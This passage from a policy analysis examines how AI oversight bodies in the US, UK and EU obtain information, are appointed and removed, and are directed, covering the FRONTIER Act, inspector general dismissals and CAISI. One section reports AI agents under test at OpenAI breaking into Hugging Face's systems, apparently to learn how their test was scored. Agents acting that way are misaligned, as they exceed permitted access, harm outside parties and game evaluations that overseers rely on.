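- The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can ask for the complete assessment of a very large developer, along with its supporting materials.

The extra assessments are the closest thing in the bill to an investigation. The licensed evaluator would conduct them, and the developer would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. If the developer limited that access in any important way, the evaluator would have to describe the limits in its report. The government could then read everything the evaluator had collected.

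This arrangement gives a private firm a stronger right of access than the government has. The bill fines a very large developer for obstructing its evaluator, but the list of offences omits the subsection that lets the Under Secretary see the full assessment and supporting materials, so a developer that withheld them would face no fine under that list. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, which would put the Under Secretary in much the same position as the GAO. Adding that subsection's letter to the list would fix this.

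The text is unclear about the middle tier. One paragraph gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted copy of the yearly audit, but another requires developers to submit the unredacted version of anything they publish with redactions. A developer's lawyers would presumably rely on the first paragraph.

The Under Secretary would receive incident reports from developers in the bottom tier but would have no express power to ask them follow-up questions. This could matter a great deal, because a small company with a powerful model may have weaker security than a large one. A short clause could let the Under Secretary subpoena records and testimony from any frontier developer after an incident, without burdening small companies that have not had one.

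### Power to stop a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
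3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs new findings.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before then, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. Nobody else in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk.

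These are severe penalties, but the Secretary would often have trouble getting the evidence to justify an order. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk at a very large developer would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours. Nobody would have that duty for smaller developers, so the Secretary would have to rely on incident reports, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies or whatever the developer chose to provide. A company that suspected its model was dangerous would have a reason to provide very little, since the Secretary would have to prove the danger at the hearing.

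An evidence rule like the one suggested earlier for missing test results would help here. If a developer refused to answer questions about a possible imminent danger, the Secretary could treat the refusal as evidence for a provisional order. The order would expire within 45 days, and the developer could end the dispute sooner by answering.

### State laws and the November proposals

The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. But a state could argue that a law already in force imposes no "new" obligations. If the bill did override the state laws, it would replace California's narrow definition of an incident with a better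 one, but it would also stop states from filling gaps in the federal government's powers.

Trahan published changes to the bill on 19 November 2026. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for corporate risk managers, reports that the revised version would make federal law a floor for state laws, create an Office of AI Security and guarantee evaluators a continuing presence inside developers. Incident reports would cover more kinds of deception and incidents involving critical infrastructure. The post lists no new subpoena or inspection power.

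It also mentions civil penalties for near misses. Penalizing developers for hiding a near miss would encourage reporting, but penalizing the near miss itself would encourage them not to notice it. American aviation regulators usually waive the penalty when a pilot promptly reports an unintentional violation, because they would rather know about it.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states and Maloy saying it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. The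 announcement does not specify whether the government could also compel developers to answer its own questions. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so they have time to add that power.

Two other proposals would give overseers much closer access to the models. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a 2025 Senate bill that would keep an advanced model off the market until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme. The programme would examine the model's training data and weights. A developer that refused access presumably could not sell the model, so the government would rarely need a subpoena. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside the companies, as is done at banks and nuclear plants. These examiners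 could see problems in a model that a company never intended to sell, which a test before release might miss.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face published an account of the break-in, and OpenAI published its own five days later. The table shows what each body could have compelled OpenAI to disclose.

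| Body or law | What it could have compelled | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | From 2 August, documents, further information and access to the model | OpenAI could object if the model was not on the EU market |
| UK AISI | Nothing | No statutory powers |
| CAISI | Nothing | No statutory powers |
| California's SB 53 | Probably no incident report | Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury |
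| California's Attorney General | Records and answers, under general investigative powers | Needs a possible violation of state law to investigate |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | Not in force until January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably nothing | Passed only that spring, and Illinois laws normally take effect the following January |
| FRONTIER Act, if it had been law | A report within 72 hours, then an extra assessment by a licensed evaluator | OpenAI could dispute whether it had lost control |

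The European office had the best claim, but its enforcement powers began only after the break-in. California might have argued that the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. OpenAI could have answered that the episode did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no way to test that answer.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a report would probably have been due, because the bill does not require an injury. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a developer could say it never lost control because it could still switch its agents off. The Under Secretary should define the term by regulation before the next case. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, since the Secretary would have had to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

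METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced the most revealing public account because OpenAI chose to let it investigate. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could see what the intruders had done on its own systems, but to establish their motives, an investigator needs the developer's records of what the agents wrote as they worked.

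OpenAI could have refused METR access without breaking any of the AI laws in the table. It deserves credit for granting access, and its decision supports the argument that voluntary cooperation can produce more than the law requires. But another developer might refuse, particularly if its agents' motives looked worse.

If OpenAI had refused, the public might have waited much longer. Federal prosecutors can use a grand jury to obtain records of a computer intrusion, but grand jury secrecy generally keeps those records from the public and from the agencies responsible for AI safety. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times, and it can seek internal records through the lawsuit. By then, METR's findings had been public for about three months.

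## Appointing, removing and abolishing the overseer

Someone who cannot stop an oversight body from getting information may find it easier to replace the overseer or abolish the body. In 2016, the US Congress changed the law so that agencies could rarely refuse inspectors general (IGs) access to files, but it left the president free to dismiss the IGs. On 24 January 2025, four days after Donald Trump returned to office, the White House dismissed about 17 of them by email.

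### How presidents dismiss inspectors general

The 1978 Act let the president dismiss a presidentially appointed inspector general for any reason, as long as he told Congress what it was. Ronald Reagan dismissed all of them, about 15, on the day he took office in 1981. He said he needed the "fullest confidence" in anyone who held the job. After protests from both parties, he rehired about a third.

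In 2007 the House voted to give inspectors general (IGs) seven-year terms and for-cause protection, meaning they could be removed only for reasons specified in law. The Bush administration objected. The law that passed in 2008 only required the president to send Congress written reasons 30 days before removing an IG.

Barack Obama used the new procedure the following year against Gerald Walpin, the IG of the agency that runs the AmeriCorps volunteer programme. Walpin had been investigating a charity founded by one of Obama's supporters. Obama put him on leave at once and told Congress that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him. The White House later added that Walpin had seemed confused at a board meeting. Walpin sued, and an appeals court ruled that he had no clear right to get his job back.

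Trump gave Congress the same explanation in 2020. In six weeks that spring he removed or replaced five IGs and acting IGs. One of them, Michael Atkinson, who oversaw the intelligence agencies, had forwarded the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Another, Christi Grimm, the acting IG at the Department of Health and Human Services, had reported that hospitals were short of tests and protective equipment.

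Congress responded in December 2022 by requiring the president to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector general (IG). The president could put an IG on leave during the 30-day notice period only in limited circumstances, and any acting replacement had to come from an IG's office.

The 2022 law did not prevent the dismissals of January 2025. Each IG received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities". AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that the dismissals affected all but two of the cabinet agencies. Grimm, whom the Senate had since confirmed as a permanent IG, was among those dismissed. The senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Trump to ask for the missing notice and reasons. He had not replied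 when a court ruled on the dismissals eight months later, according to CBS News.

### A violation without reinstatement

Eight of the dismissed IGs sued in February 2025. That September, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) explains her reasoning. An order reinstating them required an injury that money could not repair, and the law entitled the IGs to only another 30 days in office. If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again a month later.

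Reyes put off deciding whether the IGs should get back pay until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's removal power in another case. On 20 July 2026, three weeks after that ruling, Reyes told both sides to begin preparing for a judgment without a trial. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* reproduces the docket up to that day and shows no appeal. The IGs may still win some money and a formal declaration that Trump acted illegally.

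A notice rule has some value when a president obeys it, because an inspector general (IG) gets a month to finish a report or brief Congress, and senators and journalists can check the president's detailed reasons against the facts. If the president ignores the rule, enforcement depends on Congress. The Senate could have refused to confirm any new IG until Trump explained the dismissals, but by late September 2025 it had confirmed two. One of them, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the secretary of Veterans Affairs, the department she would now oversee.

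The limits on acting replacements are also easy to satisfy. At the Education Department, the acting IG, René Rocque, told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts. Trump later gave the job to someone else from an IG's office, as the law allows. The complaint may not have been the reason, but the next acting IG may hesitate to send a similar one.

An AI oversight statute could attach consequences to the dismissal of the body's head that take effect without a lawsuit. If the president dismissed the head, the deputy could automatically take over until Congress had received the reasons. On the same day, the body could send the relevant committees a confidential list of its open inquiries and any draft findings. The president could still remove the head, but could no longer easily suppress a report by doing so.

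### The Comptroller General's 15 years

The Comptroller General, who leads the GAO for a single 15-year term, has more secure tenure than any other American overseer. Only Congress, not the president, can remove a Comptroller General, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution on grounds such as neglect of duty, and it has never done so.

Congress also has a formal role in the choice. When the post becomes vacant, a 1980 law requires a commission of ten congressional leaders and senior committee members from both parties to form and recommend at least three people to the president. The president then nominates someone, and the Senate votes on the nominee.

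*Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) describes how past GAO chiefs were chosen. In 1981 the commission proposed eight candidates, and Reagan nominated Charles Bowsher. After Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the two parties could not agree and sent separate lists, but Bill Clinton chose David Walker, who was on both. The next commission interviewed about 20 people and again split along party lines before Obama chose Gene Dodaro.

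The last two searches each left the GAO without a permanent head for at least two years. A vacancy is less dangerous there than it would be elsewhere because the law lets the outgoing Comptroller General choose an acting one from the GAO's own staff. Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has led the office since December 30, according to GAO's *Acting Comptroller General of the United States*. She had worked there for more than 30 years.

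In November 2026 Republican leaders skipped the commission. Staff on the Senate Homeland Security Committee asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon and wanted them by eight the next morning. The following Monday, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office (OMB), to lead the GAO. The GAO has repeatedly accused the administration of illegally withholding money that Congress had approved, and OMB had been slow to answer the GAO's questions about the funding freezes.

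*White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reports objections from Democrats and doubts among a few Republicans. Rand Paul, the committee's chairman, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and could submit their own list, as each party had done under Obama. His committee has since approved the nomination. According to *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026), the full Senate is likely to vote before the end of the year, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, has blocked an attempt to include Ueland in a vote on a group of nominees.

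The 1980 law does not require the president to choose from the commission's list. If the Senate confirms Ueland, the rules that protected Dodaro will protect him until about 2041. A later Congress that thought him too close to the White House could remove him by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Secure tenure makes a bad appointment much harder to correct, so a statute that provides it needs a stronger appointment procedure than the 1980 law's.

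Congress itself could appoint the head of an AI body if the body only advised and reported. The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore already choose the director of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost. R Street Institute's *It’s Time to Reform the Appointment Process* discusses whether Congress should change how the GAO's head is appointed.

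### What an officer of Congress cannot do

In 1985 Congress tried to give the Comptroller General more than an auditor's job. It set limits on the federal deficit and required automatic spending cuts if the deficit was going to exceed them. The Comptroller General would calculate the cuts, and the president had to order them unchanged.

The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that an officer whom Congress can remove will answer to Congress, and that Congress may pass laws but not carry them out. Justice Byron White thought the danger was imaginary, since the president could veto a joint resolution to remove the Comptroller General.

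An AI body modelled on the GAO could therefore test models that developers provided, examine how agencies use AI and publish its findings. It could not fine a developer, license an evaluator or order a company to withdraw a model.

Forcing a company to hand over records is a harder case. Congressional committees can subpoena companies when they need information to write laws. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court suggested that officials whom Congress appoints may gather information, but held that they may not sue to enforce the law. It would be safest for the AI body to draft a subpoena and a committee to issue it. Committee chairs have been reluctant to issue subpoenas for the GAO when that meant confronting a president of their own party, though they may be more willing to confront a company.

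### The end of protected commissioners

Until 2026, an independent commission seemed the obvious alternative. Congress had protected members of many such commissions from being removed without cause, and the Supreme Court had upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Commissioners could write rules and fine companies without fearing dismissal for an unpopular decision.

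On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies on behalf of the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority held all of this to be executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it at the head of an agency.

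Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result on grounds of democratic accountability. Voters cannot remove a commissioner themselves, and it makes little sense for them to vote against a president over a commissioner he had no power to dismiss. Roberts wrote that such officials stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can dismiss them, as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

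Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal by the president and that Congress has created independent commissions since 1887. She predicted "chaos" as courts tried to work out which other officials had lost their protection from removal.

She also objected to the exception the Court made for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Fed's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, for cause, but had not given her a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A new AI agency would have no comparable history to rely on.

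Roberts's argument has some force for an AI regulator that can take a product off the market. If the regulator blocked a valuable model by mistake, voters would want an elected politician to answer for the error. The argument is much weaker for a body that only tests models and reports on them, because its reports bind no one. A president who dismisses the head of such a body to suppress a bad result hides information that voters need to hold him accountable.

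The majority left a little room for such bodies. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", but that a body that carries out the law against private parties exercises executive power. Together with *Bowsher*, this means that a federal AI body can have either a head whom the president cannot dismiss or the power to give orders to developers, but probably not both.

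The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect officials below the head of an agency. The Department of Justice dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, in an email that cited the president's constitutional powers, and a judge held the dismissal unlawful (Furman, 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). In December another judge let a former immigration judge pursue a similar claim (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). Higher courts may disagree, but for now the career staff who would test AI models have more legal protection than their director.

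### Emptying a body without abolishing it

President Joe Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to investigate serious hacks. Its members came from government and the security industry. In 2024 the board concluded that avoidable mistakes at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email, including the Commerce Secretary's. It then began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into several American telephone companies.

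Within about a day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees, including this board. The department said the decision was meant to stop the misuse of resources. The executive order was still in force, but the board had no members left to finish the Salt Typhoon investigation.

Critics had complained that some board members worked for companies with an interest in its findings. The department could have replaced only those members. Because the board was set up under an executive order, its members had no fixed terms to defend in court, and the government could stop their work without a vote in Congress.

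A body created by statute is harder to close, but it may still be easy to disable, even without a budget cut. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left one member, too few for the quorum needed to act as a board.

CAISI has no statute of its own and has struggled to keep a director. Elizabeth Kelly, who led it when it was called the AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. Collin Burns took over in April 2026 and left less than a week later. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, relays a Washington Post report that the administration, which was in a dispute with Anthropic, forced Burns out because he had worked there.

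The next director, former Energy Department official Chris Fall, resigned in July without a public explanation. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since then. In November, ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent leader. If NIST and the center disagree about a test result, Raman has to represent both sides.

A government can also bypass an oversight body. In July 2026 the White House started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate fixes for software weaknesses, which is close to CAISI's work. Сизов notes that CAISI was not among the federal bodies it named.

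The Burns case also shows why a statute should set rules for candidates from industry. Someone who has just left a developer has a conflict of interest, but a ban would exclude many of the best-qualified candidates. The statute could instead require a director to sell any shares in AI companies and leave decisions about a former employer to the deputy for two years. The administration would then have had a weaker excuse for removing Burns over his work at Anthropic, though it could still have done so.

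### The official in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for most of its implementation, including licensing evaluators. The July 2026 text creates the post in one line of its definitions, which lets the Commerce Secretary choose who fills it. The president nominates the department's other under secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them.

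The bill sets no term of office, qualifications or line of succession for the Under Secretary. An earlier draft gave many of the same duties to the director of CAISI, whom the Secretary would also have appointed.

The November revision would establish the Office of AI Security in statute, which would make it harder to dissolve than the Cyber Safety Review Board but would not protect the person who runs it. The revision should also specify how that person is appointed and who takes over if the post becomes vacant.

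Senate confirmation would include a public hearing where senators could ask about a nominee's investments and past employers. It would also take time, and the bill calls for many of the rules within 180 days. The career deputy could run the office until the Senate voted, as Brown does at the GAO.

Appointment by the Secretary could make it easier for Congress to protect an official from dismissal. The Supreme Court has twice let Congress restrict the dismissal of certain officials appointed by department heads, and *Slaughter* did not expressly overrule those cases. The Congressional Research Service considers their future uncertain. The Court had described those cases as an exception for officials with limited duties and no authority to make policy. The Under Secretary would write national rules, so for-cause protection for that post would probably fail. A chief examiner under the Secretary,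 with power only to investigate and report, would have a better chance of keeping it.

### Designs that remain in the United States

Congress still has several ways to make an AI body harder to capture, though most of them only raise the cost of interference.

| Design | What it achieves | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An examining body inside Congress | The president cannot dismiss its head | It cannot give orders to developers |
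| A fixed term for a head in the executive branch | A new president has to dismiss the head openly | Trump dismissed the FBI director, James Comey, less than four years into a ten-year term |
| Required qualifications | Senators have a standard by which to reject a nominee | They can ignore it |
| Automatic succession by a career deputy | The president cannot immediately install an ally | The president may try to remove the deputy as well |
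| Written reasons to Congress | The public can check the explanation | A court may not reinstate the official |
| A commission that needs votes from both parties | The president's party cannot act alone | Vacancies or disagreements can stop all work |
| A state body | *Slaughter* does not apply to state officials | Congress can override state law |

The best federal arrangement is probably for a body inside Congress to test models and publish its findings, and for an official in the Commerce Department to enforce the rules. The law could require that official to answer each serious finding in public within 30 days. The president could still replace the official with someone who did nothing, but could not replace the examiner in Congress, who would report the inaction.

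Developers would then have to deal with two bodies that might ask for the same tests, though a shared filing system could reduce the duplication. The examining body would still need a committee's help to compel a reluctant company, so the Commerce official should have to give the examining body any developer records it requests.

Rules requiring notice of a dismissal and reasons for it face some legal risk after *Slaughter*. The administration had already argued in the IG case that limits on dismissing inspectors general violated the president's constitutional powers. A 30-day wait delays the president, whereas a duty to explain a dismissal afterwards does not, so an AI statute could put the two requirements in separate clauses to let a court strike down the wait and keep the explanation.

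States have more freedom to protect regulators from removal. California's governor appoints the members of the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private power companies, but only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote in each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. An AI commission on this model could fine developers, and its members would still be protected from removal. The Supreme Court now denies that combination to most federal agencies. But the utility commissioners' protection is in California's constitution, so an exact copy might require an amendment.

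### Choices open to other countries

*Bowsher* and *Slaughter* do not restrict other countries. Britain's chief public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, serves a single ten-year term. The prime minister needs the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, usually an opposition MP, before asking the House of Commons to approve a candidate. Removing the auditor requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament. Parliament could give the head of the AI Security Institute the same protection and also let the institute fine developers.

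The institute has no founding statute, so ministers could close it without legislation, just as they renamed it in 2025. If it had a statute, they would need Parliament's consent to close it, though a government with a large majority could usually get that.

EU law limits how member states can remove some regulators. In 2012 Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority, ending the commissioner's six-year term more than two years early, and presented the change as a reorganisation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this violated the independence that EU law guarantees to data protection authorities, because a regulator who can lose office through a reorganisation may try to please the government.

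The European AI Office lacks that guarantee because it is part of the European Commission. To protect an AI body against a reorganisation like Hungary's, a legislature could require that the body's head move to any successor that takes over its work and serve out the rest of the term there.

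## Freedom from orders about what to investigate and publish

A government can leave an overseer in office and still order them to drop inquiries or withhold reports. The Inspector General Act forbids most such orders. No comparable law protects the British or American AI institute, and both governments have changed what their institutes work on.

### The rule and its exceptions

Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which now contains the Inspector General Act, an inspector general (IG) works under the "general supervision" of the agency's head. The head can delegate that supervision only to the second-ranking official, and nobody else in the agency may supervise the IG. Neither official may "prevent or prohibit" the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena. The head can suggest a topic or complain about a poor audit, but the IG decides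 what to do.

Congress made exceptions for agencies that handle sensitive information. The GAO counted seven in *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009): the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security and the Treasury, the Postal Service, the Federal Reserve Board and the CIA. The four departments have slightly different rules.

- **Defense:** The Secretary may stop work that requires access to operational plans, intelligence or certain criminal investigations, if this is necessary to preserve national security interests. The IG must tell Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary must send Congress the reasons within another 30, according to the U.S. Code.
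- **Treasury:** The U.S. Code also lets the Secretary protect undercover operations, confidential sources and policy discussions that could move markets. The Secretary must give the IG written reasons, and the IG has 30 days to send Congress a copy. The Secretary has no such power over the separate IG for tax administration.
- **Justice:** The Attorney General must likewise give the IG written reasons.
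- **Homeland Security:** The IG must notify the president and Congress of the Secretary's order and tell them whether he agrees with it.

An AI statute should not copy the Treasury's exception for market-sensitive policy. A few AI companies now make up a large share of the stock market, so a minister could call almost any finding about them market-sensitive.

Agency heads have rarely used these powers. When the GAO asked the IG offices at all seven agencies, only the Justice Department's reported a case, from 1998. But an agency can obstruct an audit without using them, as the FBI did when it withheld files.

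### A report held back for six months

In 1996 a newspaper series linked cocaine dealers in Los Angeles to the Contras, CIA-backed rebels in Nicaragua. The Justice Department's IG reviewed how the department had investigated and prosecuted the people involved. On 23 January 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno ordered him to postpone his finished report because it contained information about an ongoing drug investigation. He told Congress the same day. Reno withdrew her objection on 14 July, and he published the report unchanged eight days later.

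The delay looks justified, since it ended when the drug investigation did. But an Attorney General who wanted to suppress the report could have tried other methods, most of which the Act now prohibits.

Every six months, an inspector general must summarise the office's work in a report, which the agency's head must send to Congress within 30 days. The head may attach comments disputing the findings but has no power to rewrite the report.

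She could also have kept the dispute quiet. Under the U.S. Code, the six-monthly report must now describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the IG's independence and every audit the IG has closed without telling the public.

If the report had revealed a continuing abuse, six months would have been too long for Congress to wait to hear about it. An IG who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must immediately report it to the agency's head, who has seven days to forward the report, known as a seven-day letter, to Congress with any comments. In an odd exception, the Treasury Secretary can choose when to forward a seven-day letter from the department's tax IG about sensitive law enforcement work, even though the Secretary cannot stop that IG's audits.

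An agency might also accept a finished report and never release it. The Act now requires IGs to post on their own websites any document that recommends corrective action, within three days of sending the final version to the agency's head. This rule would not have forced the release of the 1998 report, because it does not permit IGs to publish legally protected information. It also does not cover reports that make no recommendations. An evaluation that only describes what an AI model can do might not recommend anything, so an AI statute should require the body to post every finished evaluation.

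Finally, the department's lawyers could have advised the IG that he had no right to publish. The Act requires IGs to get their legal advice from a lawyer who reports to them or to another IG.

### Pressure without an order

An agency can use its power to stop an audit without formally invoking it, as the Department of Homeland Security recently showed. The department's general counsel, James Percival, reminded the inspector general's office that the Secretary, Kristi Noem, could stop its work. He also asked for a list of everything the office was investigating, including criminal cases. Duckworth (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Noem that a reasonable observer would take the reminders as a threat.

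The IG, Joseph Cuffari, wrote in a March 2026 letter to Congress that Noem wanted the list so that she could consider whether to end any of the work. Another Democratic senator attached Cuffari's letter to one of his own (Peters, 2026). No secretary had formally used the power against Cuffari, but he listed 11 cases in which the department had denied his office access to information, including one that held up a review related to the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

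Percival had told Cuffari to justify his requests for records under "six distinct variables". Cuffari replied that the variables did not come from the Act. An IG who relied on Percival's office for legal advice would have found it much harder to give that reply.

The Standing's *DHS systematically obstructed its inspector general* (2026) reports that Percival denied that he or Noem wanted to halt any investigation. He said Noem only wanted to assess whether using the power might ever be appropriate. In The Blaze's *Democrat senator rages when Noem dares to enforce the law*, a department spokeswoman argued that Congress had passed the law and could change it if Democrats disliked it. She was right, but a list of open criminal cases could also reach the people under investigation.

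Duckworth suspected, without direct evidence, that the pressure had already worked, because Cuffari's office had not quickly opened an inquiry after Border Patrol agents killed Alex Pretti, an American citizen. The Act makes such suspicions hard to test, because the Secretary has to give reasons only after formally using the power. An AI oversight body should have to record every approach from a minister's office about a particular inquiry, including reminders and requests for lists.

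The ban on interference also doesn't help if an IG does not want to investigate. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages. It also found that in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, IGs at cabinet departments issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. A 43-day government shutdown during those six months probably explains part of the drop. The rest could be due to lost staff, new priorities or timidity, but the totals don't show which.

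### Who directs the AI institutes

All three of the main AI bodies belong to a larger organisation that also promotes the technology.

| Body | Where it sits | Who sets its priorities | Protection from direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The department's ministers | None in statute |
| CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary and the White House | None in statute |
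| European AI Office | The European Commission's digital policy department | The Commission, within the duties set by the AI Act | National governments may not instruct the Commission, but the Commission directs the office |

When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not work on freedom of speech, and set up a team to work with the interior ministry to study criminal misuse of AI. The same day, it announced a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The government made the change openly, and a minister can reasonably decide that biological weapons matter more than biased chatbots. But Parliament did not have to approve the change, and ministers could narrow the institute's work again just as easily.

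In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had sent new instructions to outside scientists who worked with the American institute. NIST had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked the scientists to make "reducing ideological bias" a priority. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute that June, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In its AI Action Plan the following month, the White House told the institute to check whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's views.

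That autumn, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be correct. But if the government chooses which models to test and which results to publish, readers cannot tell whether an American model did badly on a test that was not published, or would have done badly on one that was never ordered.

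The government can also give an oversight body's work to other officials. In May 2026 Hatheway noted press reports that CAISI had been "sidelined", and that the White House was considering putting intelligence and cybersecurity officials in charge of reviews of new models. CAISI announced agreements with three more developers the next day, so it had not lost its role entirely. But in June an executive order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. This process will also determine which models the order covers (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026).

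A bill introduced in September, the American AI Security Act, would make developers give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release. This would end the reliance on voluntary access. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department and keeps most of its work secret, so the public might never learn what it found. The bill could require the agency to send an unclassified summary of each evaluation to CAISI, which would have to publish it.

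The European office has somewhat more protection. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French minister could not order the office to drop a case against a French developer. The Commission itself could, however, and it also funds European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States. The AI Act lets a panel of outside scientists formally alert the office to a dangerous model. The office does not have to act on an alert, but it could not easily claim later that it had not been warned.

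### When one department tests, promotes and restricts

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence for two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mills, the requirement covered access by foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide.

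In *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported on 26 June that the government had allowed a limited release. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on both models four days later, after reviewing national security concerns.

Accounts of the department's reasons conflict. Mills attributes the letter to a reported way around the models' safeguards, which could have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the department never explained the restrictions, and that they came after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. If the safeguards had failed that badly, the government had good reason to act quickly. But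 without a published explanation, outsiders could not rule out that the administration was punishing a company it was already in dispute with.

The Commerce Department thus restricted Anthropic's products while its own center, CAISI, was responsible for testing them. The department also promotes exports of American AI. Its officials have a reason to bury a bad test result if they want to sell a model abroad, or to exaggerate one if they want leverage over the model's developer. A developer may also share less with CAISI if it fears that the department will use the information to restrict its sales.

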